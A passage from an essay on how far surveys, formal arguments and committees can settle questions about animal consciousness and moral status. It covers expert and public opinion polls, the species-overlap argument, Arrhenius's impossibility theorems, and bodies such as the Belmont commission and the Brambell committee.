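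Confidence and attribution could also rise together among scientists with no bias. Evidence that an animal has emotions would raise both a scientist's confidence and the number of animals she credits with emotions. Evidence that an animal has none is hard to find, because an animal can fail a test for other reasons, as with the crabs that failed to avoid the shelter with the shocks. Either way, the low figures for insects are weak evidence of how many researchers believe that insects feel nothing.

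Zipple and colleagues also recalculated their results using only confident answers, those rated 4 or 5. The share who credited most fish with emotions rose from 52% to 81%, and for insects it rose from 25% to 45%. Confident respondents were also more comfortable discussing their views at professional meetings, so the scientists who speak publicly may be surer than their colleagues. This is a reason for caution about public statements by experts, such as the New York Declaration on insects and other animals, which Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) reported as a new consensus.

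### What the British public thinks

In June 2021, while Parliament was considering the bill that became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act, the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 1,963 people in the UK and weighted the results to match the population. Its *Submission of Evidence to Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill* shows that 83% agreed that lobsters can feel pain, compared with 81% for octopuses, 78% for crabs, 77% for fish, 73% for honeybees and 54% for flies.

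Only 59% agreed that lobsters are sentient, 24 points fewer than agreed that they feel pain. Anything that feels pain is sentient, so the gap probably reflects how people understand the word "sentient". The share who disagreed rose by only about 6 points, from 3% to 9%, while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed or said they didn't know rose by 18. A politician could make the public seem convinced by quoting only the figure for pain, or doubtful by quoting only the figure for sentience.

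The pollsters also asked whether people should take an animal's pain into consideration *if* it can feel pain. For dogs 96% agreed, and for lobsters 78%. For flies only 42% agreed, and 35% disagreed. Some of those who disagreed may have ignored the "if" because they were sure that flies feel nothing. But more people thought that flies feel pain than agreed that their pain should be considered, so some respondents must hold the first view without the second. Proof that flies suffer wouldn't be enough to persuade them.

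The statement with the most agreement, at 91%, was that people should be careful about potentially harming an animal if relevant experts think there is some evidence that it could feel pain. This is the strongest support in any of these surveys for the view that people can settle how to act without settling what consciousness is. But the wording made agreement easy, because "careful" could mean anything from stunning a lobster before cooking it to not eating it, and Rethink Priorities didn't mention any cost, such as higher food prices.

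### Whether the public is too sceptical

The social psychologist Stefan Leach and his colleagues, whose research Medical Xpress (2023) reported, think ordinary people are too sceptical of animal minds, given the available evidence. Kristof Dhont, one of the researchers, linked this scepticism to the way people use animals for food, research and entertainment. The finding fits the experiment in which people credited sheep with less of a mind after being reminded that the sheep would become food.

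To say that people are too sceptical, however, one has to know how sceptical they should be, and Jaeger, Leach and Zipple (2025) acknowledge in *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals* that no unambiguous benchmark exists. They used experts as the benchmark, comparing a nationally representative sample of 444 Americans with 100 behavioural ecologists, evolutionary biologists and other animal researchers. If laypeople credit animals with more than the experts do, that would suggest that they project human feelings onto animals, and if they credit them with less, that they play down the minds of animals they use.

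Comparing laypeople's answers with experts' is a sensible way to measure the difference between the groups, but it can't show which group is right. If the experts say no whenever they are unsure, a layperson who thinks fish have emotions could look gullible beside them even if she has judged the same evidence better.

Existing surveys don't show that the public is always more sceptical than philosophers about animal minds. In a British survey, 54% of people thought that flies feel pain, which requires consciousness. In a separate survey, only 34.5% of philosophers accepted that some flies are conscious. The comparison is loose because the surveys asked different questions of people from different countries. But the gap of about 20 points is hard to explain if ordinary people are simply reluctant to believe that animals have minds.

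### When agreement is evidence

Surveys can show that a claimed consensus doesn't exist, as Francken and colleagues did for theories of consciousness, but it is much harder to show that a consensus is correct. Bourget and Chalmers say that philosophers' views might offer some guidance to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it. They don't know whether it does, so they don't claim this for their results. Doctors, for example, long shared the mistaken belief that newborn babies could not feel pain.

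Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently and from different starting points. Functionalists and dualists who agree about cats can't all be relying on the same theory of consciousness, but they may all be relying on the same feeling that cats are like people. If so, agreement among a thousand philosophers is little stronger as evidence than one person's intuition.

Animal researchers seem to rely partly on that kind of likeness. When Zipple and colleagues asked them what an animal needs in order to have emotions, 91% said facial expressions were not at all necessary, and 81% said this about a close evolutionary relationship to humans. Yet 51% said facial expressions had been at least somewhat important to their own answers, and 68% said the same of relatedness. A quarter said they had taken domestication into account, though only 6% thought it at all necessary.

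Some of these mismatches, which Zipple and colleagues treat as bias, are defensible. A trait can be good evidence of emotion without being necessary for it, as a fever is evidence of infection even though some infections don't cause one. A monkey's face may reveal a feeling that an octopus can't show, and an animal closely related to humans is more likely to have inherited the same emotional systems. Relying on domestication is harder to defend, since taming an animal doesn't obviously give it feelings, though people may know dogs better than wolves.

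This matters for policy because the British public seems willing to defer to experts. If 91% of people will be careful with any animal that experts think might feel pain, the animals that benefit will be those that experts identify. Experts are likely to be slow to identify an animal that has no readable facial expressions and no close relationship to humans, even if it suffers, and some scientists who are unsure whether it feels anything will say that it feels nothing.

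## What formal argument can settle in ethics

Counting answers shows only how many people hold a view. Philosophers have long hoped that careful argument could show whether the view is right, and some have tried to say what standard a moral argument should meet.

### Sidgwick's tests and Rawls's method

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, set four conditions for a moral claim that people could safely reason from:

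1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other claims that seem self-evident.
4. Nobody whose judgement is equally reliable denies it.

Sidgwick explained the need for reflection by comparing morality with etiquette. Members of polite society could see what was polite as immediately and clearly as they saw what was right, although politeness rested only on custom. He suspected that every moral code contains rules that seem obvious but are also only customs. Someone who finds it obvious that pigs are food and dogs are not might wonder whether that is such a rule.

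The fourth condition is very demanding. Sidgwick thought that if two people disagree, and neither has more reason to suspect the other's judgement than her own, each should become neutral, at least for a time. Few philosophers could then be confident about whether eating meat is wrong, since the profession is split over it. A vegetarian might suspect the judgement of meat-eaters because they have a stake in the answer, but a vegetarian who has campaigned for years has a stake in it too.

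Nearly all the moral rules of common sense failed Sidgwick's tests in the same way. Almost everyone accepts the rules while they are vague, but people stop agreeing when someone makes them precise. Most people think promises bind, for example, but they disagree about whether a promise still binds when circumstances have changed.

Sidgwick thought the principles behind utilitarianism did better on these tests. In *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, Thomas Hurka argues that they don't, because Sidgwick's statements of his own axioms are ambiguous. He adds that Sidgwick lacked W. D. Ross's later idea of a duty that holds other things being equal. A principle such as "Keep promises unless something more important conflicts" avoids many of Sidgwick's objections. So even philosophers who accept the tests can disagree about which principles pass them.

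John Rawls described a different method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgements about cases and looks for principles that would explain them. When the two conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of. Any judgement or principle can be revised, and she stops when they all fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

According to Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, Rawls thought that Sidgwick had used this method, while Peter Singer thinks Sidgwick built his case on self-evident principles. This matters for animals because the two readings give ordinary opinion different roles. If principles have to fit people's judgements, the widespread judgement that eating meat is permissible counts against any principle that forbids it. If self-evident principles come first, that judgement may simply be a mistake. But Rawls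 told people to set aside judgements made when they stand to gain from the answer, and on a strict reading that would exclude most people's judgements about meat.

### Three claims that can't all be true

The best-known formal argument about animals concerns three claims:

1. It is wrong to harm humans with very limited cognitive capacities for the sake of minor benefits to others.
2. It is permissible to harm animals of equal or greater capacities in the same way for the same benefits.
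3. No morally relevant difference separates these humans from these animals.

Most people accept the first two premises, and many find it hard to name a difference that would make the third false. Philosophers call this the argument from species overlap, because the capacities of some humans overlap with those of some animals. An older name, the argument from marginal cases, suggested that some humans were marginal.

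The claims conflict only if people should treat similar cases alike. Sidgwick thought this principle self-evident. He held that one individual may not treat another in a way that would be wrong if their places were reversed, unless a difference in their natures or circumstances gives a reasonable ground for doing so. But he admitted in *The Methods of Ethics* that this gives incomplete guidance and only puts the burden of proof on whoever treats the two differently.

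The conflict also appears in regulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes the US Food and Drug Administration's "Animal Rule", which lets companies show that a drug works by testing it on animals when testing it on people would be unethical or impractical. Animals that resemble humans more closely give better evidence, so the resemblance becomes a reason to expose them to harm.

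Singer and the philosopher Tom Regan both reject the second claim, for different reasons. Singer's principle of equal consideration implies that a benefit too small to justify causing a baby pain is also too small to justify causing a pig the same pain. Regan argued that mammals with beliefs, desires, memories and a sense of their own future are "subjects of a life" and have rights that benefits to others cannot override. Singer could therefore approve in principle of an experiment on ten pigs that would cure thousands of people, while Regan could not.

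Singer also rejects part of what many people mean by the first claim. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), he argues for replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that covers animals as well as humans. This view may raise the status of some animals, but it also lowers that of some humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reports that some critics find comparisons between disabled people and animals unnecessary and offensive.

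Defenders of species membership reject the third claim. One argument, associated with the philosopher Carl Cohen, is that every human belongs to a kind whose members typically become rational, even if a particular human never does. DeGrazia and Millum reply in *Moral Status* that every human also belongs to many other kinds, such as primates, mammals and animals, and that singling out species is arbitrary. Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, argues that a feature can justify treating individuals differently only on the basis of that feature. If a job requires strength, an employer may choose strong applicants, but not men on the grounds that men are stronger on average. Similarly, if rationality is what matters, it can justify favouring rational beings, but not favouring humans as such.

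Some philosophers keep the first claim without explaining it. In *A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status*, Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas hold that people with profound intellectual disabilities have the same moral status as other humans and a higher status than any animal. They admit that they have no satisfying theory to explain this and that the most satisfying theory they know implies it is false, but they trust the judgement more than the theory. Their position is consistent, since it implies only that some relevant difference exists and that nobody has yet identified it. But a defender of slavery could have said the same about his own convictions, so critics will ask why this judgement deserves more trust.

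Contractualists, who think of morality as the rules rational agents would agree on, also reject the third claim. Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue*, argues that animals make no direct moral claims on people, while human babies and senile old people do. One of his reasons for including these humans is social stability. Most people care about their babies and ageing parents as deeply as they care about anything, so they would not keep to rules that left them unprotected. Carruthers still criticises cruelty to animals, but for what it shows about the cruel person's character.

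His account makes the status of a baby depend on how much other people care about babies. It also has trouble excluding pets, since some people love their dogs as much as their relatives. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that all the well-known contract theories assume from the start that animals lack basic moral standing. Carruthers has a similar complaint about attempts to include animals. He says that if some of the agents who draw up the rules have to speak for animals, they must already believe that animals count, so the contract doesn't explain why animals count.

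Logic can't settle which of these schools is right. The three claims can be true or false in eight combinations, and the argument rules out only the one in which all three are true. Faunalytics' *Species Overlap* summarises a paper by Oscar Horta that presents the result as a choice. People can apply the usual criteria consistently and accept that it is permissible to use some humans as they now use animals, or they can reject those criteria and stop exploiting animals. Both options are logically consistent, but almost nobody would accept the first.

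Research on pain can weaken one reason for rejecting the third claim. If pigs felt nothing, that would be a large and relevant difference between a pig and a baby. The better the evidence that an animal suffers, the harder it is to give this reason, and anyone who wants to keep the first two claims must find another.

### A proof that good principles conflict

Population ethics is the study of when one possible population is better than another, where the two may differ in the number of people or in how well their lives go. Its arguments are among the most rigorous in moral philosophy, but they have produced little agreement.

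The simplest theory adds up everyone's welfare. It implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, notes that if animals count in the total, the larger population could be made up of sheep.

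Other theories avoid this but have another implication that is hard to accept. Suppose that each life changes the value of the world by its welfare minus some critical level, say 10. Adding 100 people at 5, whose lives are worth living, then makes the world worse by 500, while adding five people at −20, whose lives are miserable, makes it worse by only 150. It would therefore be better to add the miserable people, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion.

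Arrhenius proved that the trouble is general. He began with three principles:

- *Dominance.* If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- *Addition.* If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
- *Minimal non-extreme priority.* Adding enough people with excellent lives, together with one person whose life is slightly bad, is at least as good as adding the same total number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

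He then showed that any theory that follows these principles implies either the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion or the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The last of these says that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare.

The proof is easier to follow with numbers. Let 100 be an excellent life, 0 a neutral one, and 1 to 4 lives barely worth living. Suppose for illustration that ten is a large enough number of people at 100 for each step. Then compare five populations:

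| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 2,020 people at 2 |
| B | 20 people at 100 and 2,000 at 1 |
| C | 20 people at 100 and one at −1 |
| D | 10 people at 100 and 11 at 4 |
| E | 10 people at 100 and 2,010 at 3 |

A is at least as good as B, because A is equal and B has a slightly lower average (1.98). Denying this means accepting the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. B is at least as good as C, because both contain the same 20 people at 100, and B adds lives worth living where C adds a bad life. Denying this means accepting the Sadistic Conclusion. C is at least as good as D by minimal non-extreme priority.

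Showing that D is at least as good as E takes more steps. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, one must say that ten people at 100 are at least as good as any number of people at 4, including 2,020. Those 2,020 people are at least as good as E, which is unequal and has an average of about 3.5. So the ten people alone are at least as good as E. Suppose that D were worse than E. D would then also be worse than the ten people alone, so adding eleven people at 4 to those ten would be bad. By the addition principle, adding 2,010 people at 3 instead would be at least as bad. But that would make E no better than D, which contradicts the supposition.

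Together, these steps imply that A is at least as good as E. But A and E are the same size, and everyone in E is better off than anyone in A, so by dominance E is better. The six requirements therefore can't all hold.

The proof fails if some populations are not comparable, but Arrhenius doubted that a theory concerned only with welfare could justify such incomparability. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he proved another theorem that doesn't assume comparability or require a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. It relies instead on a weaker condition, which rules out cases where enough lives barely worth living make up for any amount of terrible suffering. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) offers a way out of both conclusions but calls it superficial, since the impossibility returns when one adds further plausible conditions.

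These proofs are as rigorous as arguments in ethics get, and readers can check every step. They show that a philosopher must give up something she finds compelling, but not which thing. Arrhenius concluded in 2000 that his theorem casts doubt on the project of finding a moral theory that fits people's considered beliefs, which is the aim of Rawls's method.

### What 29 authors could agree on

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and others agreed that a theory may be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agreed that the number of plausible principles implying it is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense, and that a theory's other features matter too and may be decisive.

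They did not agree that the Repugnant Conclusion is true, or even that it is meaningful. Some thought intuitions about it were unreliable, because nobody can picture such large numbers and people may imagine themselves among the lucky few. Others read the impossibility theorems as arguments for accepting it. Others doubted that "a life worth living" is defined well enough for the question to have an answer. Each author endorsed at least one of these arguments, and some rejected arguments that their co-authors endorsed. According to the statement, Parfit, who had tried for years to avoid the conclusion, later called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their implications seem implausible.

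Readers disagreed about the value of such a statement. In *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), an online discussion of the statement, one commenter accepted all its claims but thought a list of distinguished names was no substitute for argument. Another asked how anyone could know that 30 equally prominent people wouldn't sign the opposite statement. Dean Spears, a co-author, replied that the paper takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in other fields. The critics are right that the signatures are weak evidence about the Repugnant Conclusion, but they are good evidence that people with incompatible theories can agree on which objections should not be treated as decisive.

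Agreement on whether an implausible implication is enough to refute a view would help in debates about animals. Critics of integrated information theory objected that it might imply that plants are conscious, and many people reject Singer's principle because of what it implies about eating meat. If an implausible implication isn't decisive on its own, these objections aren't enough to refute either view.

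Theories that conflict in imaginary cases may also agree in practice. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* considers whether rival population theories might all recommend the same response to climate change, given the actual facts. If they do, governments can ignore the theorems when they set climate policy. Singer and Regan disagree about why animals matter, but both can oppose battery cages.

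### What "unnecessary suffering" leaves out

Almost everyone accepts that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, points out that people accept this even when they think killing is permissible. Defenders of abortion agree that it should not cause the foetus unnecessary pain, and regulators let experimenters kill laboratory animals after an experiment but restrict how much the animals may suffer.

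People agree with the premise partly because it is vague, as they do with the rules Sidgwick examined. It may therefore be less useful than it seems for settling moral questions by studying pain. On that approach, scientists would find out which animals suffer, and moral conclusions would follow from the premise.

Suffering is necessary or unnecessary only in relation to a purpose. Suppose a cook boils a lobster alive. If his purpose is to serve fresh lobster, the suffering is unnecessary, because he could split or stun the animal first. If his purpose is to serve dinner, killing the lobster is unnecessary too, because he could make pasta. But if his purpose is to keep up a family tradition of boiling lobsters alive, the suffering is necessary, because no alternative would do. Two people could agree about everything the lobster felt and still disagree about whether its suffering was necessary,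 because they disagree about which purposes count.

Cost is a second source of disagreement. Most people would probably call the suffering avoidable if a stunning machine added fifty pence to the price of each lobster, but fewer would if it added twenty pounds. Somebody has to decide how much it is reasonable to spend to prevent a few minutes of pain, and no experiment on lobsters can reveal the answer.

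If "unnecessary" is defined as "without adequate justification", everyone would accept the premise, but it would mean little more than that unjustified suffering is unjustified. It would still rule out the view that an owner may do as he likes with his animals without a reason. Like Sidgwick's principle about similar cases, it puts the burden of proof on the person who causes the harm.

Even a precise version would leave other questions open, starting with killing. McMahan imagines "unconnected individuals", which can feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires or expectations. He thinks it makes no difference whether such a creature goes on living pleasantly or is replaced by another just like it, because nothing connects the creature to its own future. Its suffering would still be bad. If some simple animals are like this, killing them painlessly and replacing them might not matter.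 Applying his view requires knowing what an animal remembers and wants, as well as whether it feels pain. It also requires accepting the view, which people who think every animal has a right to life would not do.

Trade-offs between individuals are another open question. If hurting one mouse would spare two other mice the same pain, someone who only adds up suffering should hurt the one. DeGrazia and Millum would allow this unless the mouse has rights, which in their view depend on an animal's awareness of itself over time. Persons, who understand their lives as something like a story, have the strongest rights. Animals with some awareness of themselves over time have weaker ones, and sentient animals without it probably have none. A painkiller experiment can't show where the thresholds lie or whether self-awareness over time is the right basis for rights.

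People also disagree about whether equal pain matters equally in different species. Singer answers that "pain is pain", and DeGrazia asks how a being's intelligence could affect how much a given amount of its pain matters. Shelly Kagan thinks status acts as a multiplier. If a cow has half a person's status, a pain of −10 makes the world worse by 10 when a person feels it and by only 5 when the cow does.

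McMahan finds it less intuitive that a cow's pain matters less than a person's equal pain, but he takes the idea seriously because of his case of unconnected individuals. He compares preventing pain of −100 in such a creature with preventing pain of −90 in a person. If the reason to help is twice as strong for the person, her pain counts as −180 and she comes first. If only the amount of pain matters, the creature comes first, even though the facts about pain are the same.

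This dispute is about equal pain rather than equal injury. Singer can accept that a broken leg is often worse for a person than for an animal, because it may stop her from working or looking after her children, without thinking that her pain itself matters more.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume gave a general reason why facts about pain leave many moral questions open. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he remarked that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what people ought to do without explaining the step. "Trout feel pain when hooked" doesn't imply "people ought not to hook trout for sport" without a further premise, such as that people ought not to cause pain for sport.

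The philosopher Arthur Prior showed that the gap between "is" and "ought" is hard to state exactly, because some trivial arguments cross it. For example, "trout feel pain" implies "either trout feel pain or people ought to stop fishing." But this conclusion doesn't help anyone decide whether to fish, because its first half alone is enough to make it true.

A better reply to Hume is that suffering is not a neutral fact. Someone with a bad toothache doesn't need an extra moral premise to have a reason to want it to stop. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why everyone else also has a reason to want it to stop.

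Alan Gewirth tried to supply that explanation in *Reason and Morality* (1978). His argument starts from a person who acts voluntarily for some purpose:

1. She regards her purpose as good.
2. She needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all.
3. So she must regard her freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So she must claim a right to them.
5. So she must accept that every agent has the same right.

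If this works, anyone who acts at all is committed to respecting other agents' rights, on pain of contradicting herself.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated the argument into a formal language and checked it with Isabelle, a proof-checking program. Isabelle verified the proof and found a small model in which all the premises are true together, which shows that they are consistent.

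But Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated. One is that if an agent necessarily regards something as good, there is an obligation to bring it about where possible. Another is that if something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. Both premises already contain "ought". A sceptic can accept that she values her own freedom but deny that this creates any obligation, and the check gives her no reason to change her mind. It does show her which premises to deny, and readers of the original argument could easily have missed them.

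The proof covers only agents who act voluntarily for purposes. One of McMahan's unconnected individuals would have no rights under the proof, even if that individual were in agony. Whether lobsters qualify depends on what counts as acting for a purpose, which the formal version leaves undefined.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) encodes a rival theory, Kant's ethics, in the same program and derives, for example, that lying is wrong because it requires deception. A program can verify that conclusions follow from Kant's premises and from Gewirth's, but the proofs don't establish which premises people should accept.

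### Mackie's challenge and Parfit's hope

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that no objective moral values exist, partly because moral codes vary so much between societies. He didn't argue from disagreement alone, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientific disagreements usually arise when people draw speculative conclusions from inadequate evidence, while moral disagreements are better explained by people's ways of life. On his view, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than the other way round.

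Attitudes to animals fit Mackie's explanation quite well, since reminding people that sheep become food seems to make them think sheep have less of a mind. But this kind of explanation most undermines beliefs that serve the believer's interests. It gives people reason to distrust their confidence that eating meat is fine, and much less reason to distrust a farmer's son who decides that it isn't.

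One reply to Mackie is that much moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts, such as whether lobsters feel anything. Better evidence should settle those disputes, but it won't settle all moral disagreements, since some people would disregard flies' pain even if flies can feel it.

Another reply is that philosophers are about as divided over the hard problem as over ethics, yet hardly anyone infers that there is no fact about what consciousness is. So anyone who thinks disagreement undermines ethics in particular has to rely on Mackie's explanation of moral disagreement.

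Parfit hoped that moral disagreement would shrink. He ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by observing that few people had studied ethics systematically without religious assumptions until recently, so it was too early to give up on agreement. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival theories coincide. These were Kant's theory, contractualism, and the view that people should follow the rules that would make things go best. He wrote that their defenders were "climbing the same mountain on different sides". He accepted that Mackie's challenge would have force if people still disagreed deeply after they knew all the relevant facts and had reflected carefully without distorting influences, but he thought that they would mostly agree.

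Nobody can create those conditions, so Parfit's prediction is hard to test. The prediction is most plausible for the claim that agony is bad for whoever feels it. Parfit discussed Nietzsche at length because Nietzsche seemed to deny this claim, and argued that their disagreement was less deep than it looked.

The prediction is much less plausible for the status of animals, where Parfit's three theories may not coincide. If an animal's pain is bad, a rule that makes things go best has to take it into account. A rule that nobody could reasonably reject may not, because animals can't reject rules and contractualists disagree about whether anyone should reject them on their behalf. Arrhenius's theorems raise a further difficulty, because a person who learns through reflection that her beliefs are inconsistent may have several reasonable ways to repair them. Two people could start with the same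 three claims about disabled humans and animals and reflect equally well, yet one could become a vegetarian while the other concludes that species membership matters morally.

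## Agreement reached by commissions, declarations and laws

Governments have to make rules before philosophers resolve the inconsistencies in their beliefs, so they often ask a committee to agree on what to do. Some committees have reached agreement even though their members held incompatible moral theories. The best-known of these dealt with experiments on people.

### The National Commission

In 1972 Americans learned that government doctors had spent forty years watching syphilis progress in several hundred Black men near Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. Two years later Congress set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The ethicist Albert Jonsen, one of its eleven members, recalls in *The Birth of the Belmont Report* that Congress required the commission to identify ethical principles as well as write guidelines.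 By 1978 it had made more than 100 recommendations, and many became federal regulations.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who was on the commission's staff, noticed that the members usually agreed about what to recommend, even in detail, but gave different reasons. Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, quotes his conclusion that "they could not agree why they agreed about it". Jonsen and Toulmin later built a theory of moral reasoning on this experience in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They thought moral knowledge starts with clear examples of cruelty or kindness, which even a small child "knows at a glance", and that people judge harder cases by comparing them with these. On this account, people can know that it is wrong to torment a dog without knowing which theory explains why.

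The commission's members did sometimes disagree about a case because of their principles. Beauchamp (2006), in *Children and Clinical Research*, describes how their work stalled for about a year over research that exposed children to risk without benefiting them. Some members thought strict limits would end studies that future sick children needed. Others thought such studies used children for the sake of science without their consent. Nine of the eleven eventually accepted more than minimal risk if the extra risk was minor, the procedures resembled ones the children had already experienced, and the study was likely to produce important knowledge about their condition. Robert Turtle, a lawyer who dissented, objected that this reasoning was strictly utilitarian and put an extra burden on children who were already ill.

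The commission also agreed on three principles, which it set out in the Belmont Report (1978). Beauchamp drafted most of the report. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice requires choosing subjects fairly. A Catholic and a utilitarian could both accept this list because it contains no formula for settling conflicts between the three. Beauchamp doubts that the commission, or anyone else in bioethics, has ever worked out how far benefits to society may count against respect for persons and justice.

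Except in its work on foetuses, the commission had no reason to ask whether its subjects could suffer or whether they mattered. A similar committee on the moral status of crabs would have to ask both questions, so it may find agreement harder to reach.

### Agreement on a result

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls the kind of agreement Toulmin saw "incompletely theorized" because people accept it without sharing a general theory that would justify it. For example, people can agree that the law should protect endangered species although one thinks humans have duties to nature, another worries about the stability of ecosystems, and a third hopes an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine. They can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that a particular driver broke it, without having any theory of punishment.

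People can also agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but people who accept this disagree about abortion. Similarly, people who accept that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong disagree about which suffering is necessary. A ban on boiling lobsters alive is instead an agreement on a result, which people can support for different reasons.

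Sunstein thinks agreements on results suit courts especially well. Judges have little time, must keep working together, and can show one another respect by not attacking each other's beliefs unnecessarily. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular and settle the case with the narrowest reasons that are sufficient.

One objection is that people can agree for bad reasons. If only agreement matters, a committee of lobster dealers that unanimously approves of boiling has done as well as one of biologists that unanimously condemns it. Sunstein can answer that he isn't offering agreement as proof, and that judges nearly always give some reasons. But narrow reasons may not help much with the next case. Whether a ban on boiling lobsters should extend to shrimps depends on why people supported it. If the evidence about lobsters convinced them, they may want to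 wait for similar evidence about shrimps, which scientists have hardly studied. If they were guarding against a risk, they probably won't wait. The New Republic's *The Age of Mixed Results*, a review of a later book by Sunstein on the US Supreme Court, is subtitled "Why judges owe us an account of their reasons".

In *Principles and Particularity*, Arras grants that people are surer that the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments were wrong than they are of any moral theory, and that they would reject any theory that permitted the experiments. But he objects that Jonsen and Toulmin's method of comparing cases can't show whether a new study resembles those experiments without a view about which features make cases alike. The same problem arises with animals. People agree that it is wrong to boil a cat alive and fine to boil a potato. Whether a lobster is more like the cat or the potato depends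 on whether it feels anything, so comparing cases doesn't avoid the question of which beings are conscious.

Benjamin worries about committees that reach agreement by avoiding what they disagree about. When a presidential commission on medical ethics discussed access to health care in the early 1980s, its staff wanted to call health care a right, most of the commissioners did not, and they settled on "a societal obligation". The philosopher Baruch Brody complained that they had failed to face the underlying dispute about justice. Benjamin prefers the approach of a committee on organ transplants that couldn't agree whether alcoholics should compete equally for livers, said so, and printed the arguments on both sides.

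He thinks a committee's agreement deserves weight if its members represent all the relevant viewpoints, consider every reasonable position, and let nobody dominate. A committee on farm animals can't meet the first condition in the ordinary way, because farmers can sit on it but hens can't, so someone else has to judge what the hens would object to.

### The Brambell Report

In 1964 Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* described how farmers kept hens in cages and calves in narrow crates. The British government responded by appointing a committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell, which reported in 1965. Its members agreed that welfare includes an animal's mental as well as its physical well-being, and that people assessing it should draw on evidence about the animal's feelings from its anatomy, physiology and behaviour. They thought a farm animal should at least have room to turn round,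 groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs.

The Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the government from 1979, developed this short list into the Five Freedoms. They are freedom from hunger and thirst; from discomfort; from pain, injury and disease; and from fear and distress; and freedom to express normal behaviour. Welfare schemes around the world have used them since.

Brambell's committee assumed that mammals and birds can suffer, and asked what made them suffer less. It did not use a theory of consciousness. People with different views about feelings can use both the Five Freedoms and Dawkins's two criteria.

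The committee avoided the questions that would have required the largest changes to farming, such as whether people should kill animals for food. It accepted intensive farming and proposed limits on battery cages rather than a ban. In 1968 Parliament made it an offence to cause livestock unnecessary pain or distress, but put the detailed standards into codes that farmers could depart from without automatically breaking the law. A hen in a standard battery cage couldn't stretch her wings, yet the cages remained legal in Britain until 2012, when a European ban took effect. During that time, people who defended the cages mostly cited the price of eggs and competition from abroad, and few argued that hens feel nothing.

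### Replacement, reduction and refinement

The most widely accepted rules on animal experiments come from *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), by the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch. They asked scientists to replace animals where another method would work, reduce their number to what the result requires, and refine procedures so that the animals suffer less. These "three Rs" are now part of British and European law.

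Almost any experimenter can accept the three Rs, because they don't question the purpose of the experiment. A scientist who is proud of her work on monkeys and one who regards his as a regrettable necessity can both agree to use four monkeys instead of six and to give them better painkillers. Using fewer animals can also save money. But an experiment may satisfy all three Rs and still be too trivial to justify the harm it does. British law separately requires officials to weigh the likely harm against the likely benefit. The agreement ends at this requirement, because people who follow Regan think the benefit shouldn't count at all.

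Russell and Burch settled by definition, without a theory of consciousness, which animals are conscious when they wrote of replacing "conscious living vertebrates" with material that cannot feel. Later lawmakers moved the boundary in response to evidence. The European Union's 2010 directive on animal experiments covers octopuses, squid and cuttlefish as well as vertebrates, and its preamble cites scientific evidence that these cephalopods can experience pain and distress.

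American law moved the other way. Since 2002 the Animal Welfare Act has excluded rats, mice and birds bred for research, although it covers hamsters and guinea pigs. This distinction is not based on what the animals feel, since few people would claim that hamsters feel more than mice. Laboratories use far more mice, and research organisations had argued that covering them would bring heavy costs and paperwork. Laboratories that receive federal health funding must still follow other rules for mice.

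### Two declarations

In July 2012, neuroscientists at a conference in Cambridge signed the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness. Its central claim, quoted in The Conversation, was that humans "are not unique in possessing the neurological substrates that generate consciousness". The signatories thought all mammals and birds have these substrates, as do many other animals, including octopuses.

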